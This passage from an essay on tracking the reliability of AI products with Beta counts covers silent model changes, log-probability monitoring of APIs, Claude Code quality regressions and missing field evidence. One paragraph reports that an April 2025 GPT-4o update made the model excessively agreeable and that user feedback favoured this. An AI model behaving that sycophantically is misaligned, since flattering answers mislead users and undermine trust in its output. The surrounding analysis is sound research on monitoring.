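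For the Beta model, a replacement is a change of source. If the user knows about it, she can keep her estimate but give less weight to the evidence behind it. The earlier detector, for example, has a record of Beta(91, 11) when its reliability falls to 0.5. With the full record, the estimate takes 98 checks to fall to 0.7. If she divides both parameters by ten when she hears of the change, it takes about ten checks. Unlike constant decay, this keeps her estimate precise while the source is stable.

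The company may not tell her about the change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 access points to language models from ten providers for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of possible first words or word fragments in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per access point every 14 months. For someone who verifies one answer a day, that is a stability of about 0.998 between checks.

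These changes are only suspected, because Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record to compare them with. They contacted four providers about earlier cases, and none confirmed a specific change, though one said that it made changes regularly. The test costs about 14 cents a year for hourly monitoring at one model's prices, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. It also does not show whether the new model is better or worse. A user could use it to decide when to discount her old record, but she would then need verified answers to learn the new reliability.

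A product can also become worse while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says users complained of worse results, but the company did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. The changes affected different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The direct interface to the models was unaffected, so a monitor like Chauvin's would have detected no change there.

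A broader set of tests later linked the instruction about shorter answers to a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. An individual user could hardly have measured a decline that small. If reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.87, she would need about 400 checks after the change before the difference reached two standard deviations. Many users together can notice such a decline, but their complaints are a selected sample and cannot be used to estimate θ.

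Something similar had happened the year before. Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic's admission in September 2025 that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only final answers counts these recoveries as successes, even when the user had to wait longer or work harder.

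In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI later said that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that something was off. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so if a Beta model had counted approval as success, its estimate of GPT-4o's reliability could have risen as the answers became less trustworthy.

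*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which telling people about an update helped repair trust after failures. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, reliance was usually high from the start, at 83 per cent on the first trial of one experiment. It fell to about chance only when participants were already very confident in their own answer and also learned that the AI had been consistently unhelpful. These were laboratory tasks, but a user whose product changes without notice has even less information, because nobody tells her which answers were wrong.

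### Missing evidence from deployment

None of these trials and incident reports compares a Beta estimate of an AI product's reliability in ordinary use with the product's later performance. CRiDiT applied Beta counts to participants' acceptances, and its observer staged many of the chatbot's failures. Guo and Yang tested their predictor of people's trust on laboratory data. Anthropic and OpenAI described what went wrong with their products but did not publish counts of verified right and wrong answers from before and after each change.

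It is therefore unknown whether a Beta record would have detected the decline in Claude Code before users complained, or how many false alarms it would have raised in a normal month. There is also no field evidence that the cost rule saves effort after counting the checks a team needs to estimate m separately for each type of task.

A company could test the plain record, the decayed record and the record discounted at a model change by verifying a random sample of answers of each type, starting well before a planned change and continuing after it. It could then compute all three records from the same data and compare their predictions with the later answers.
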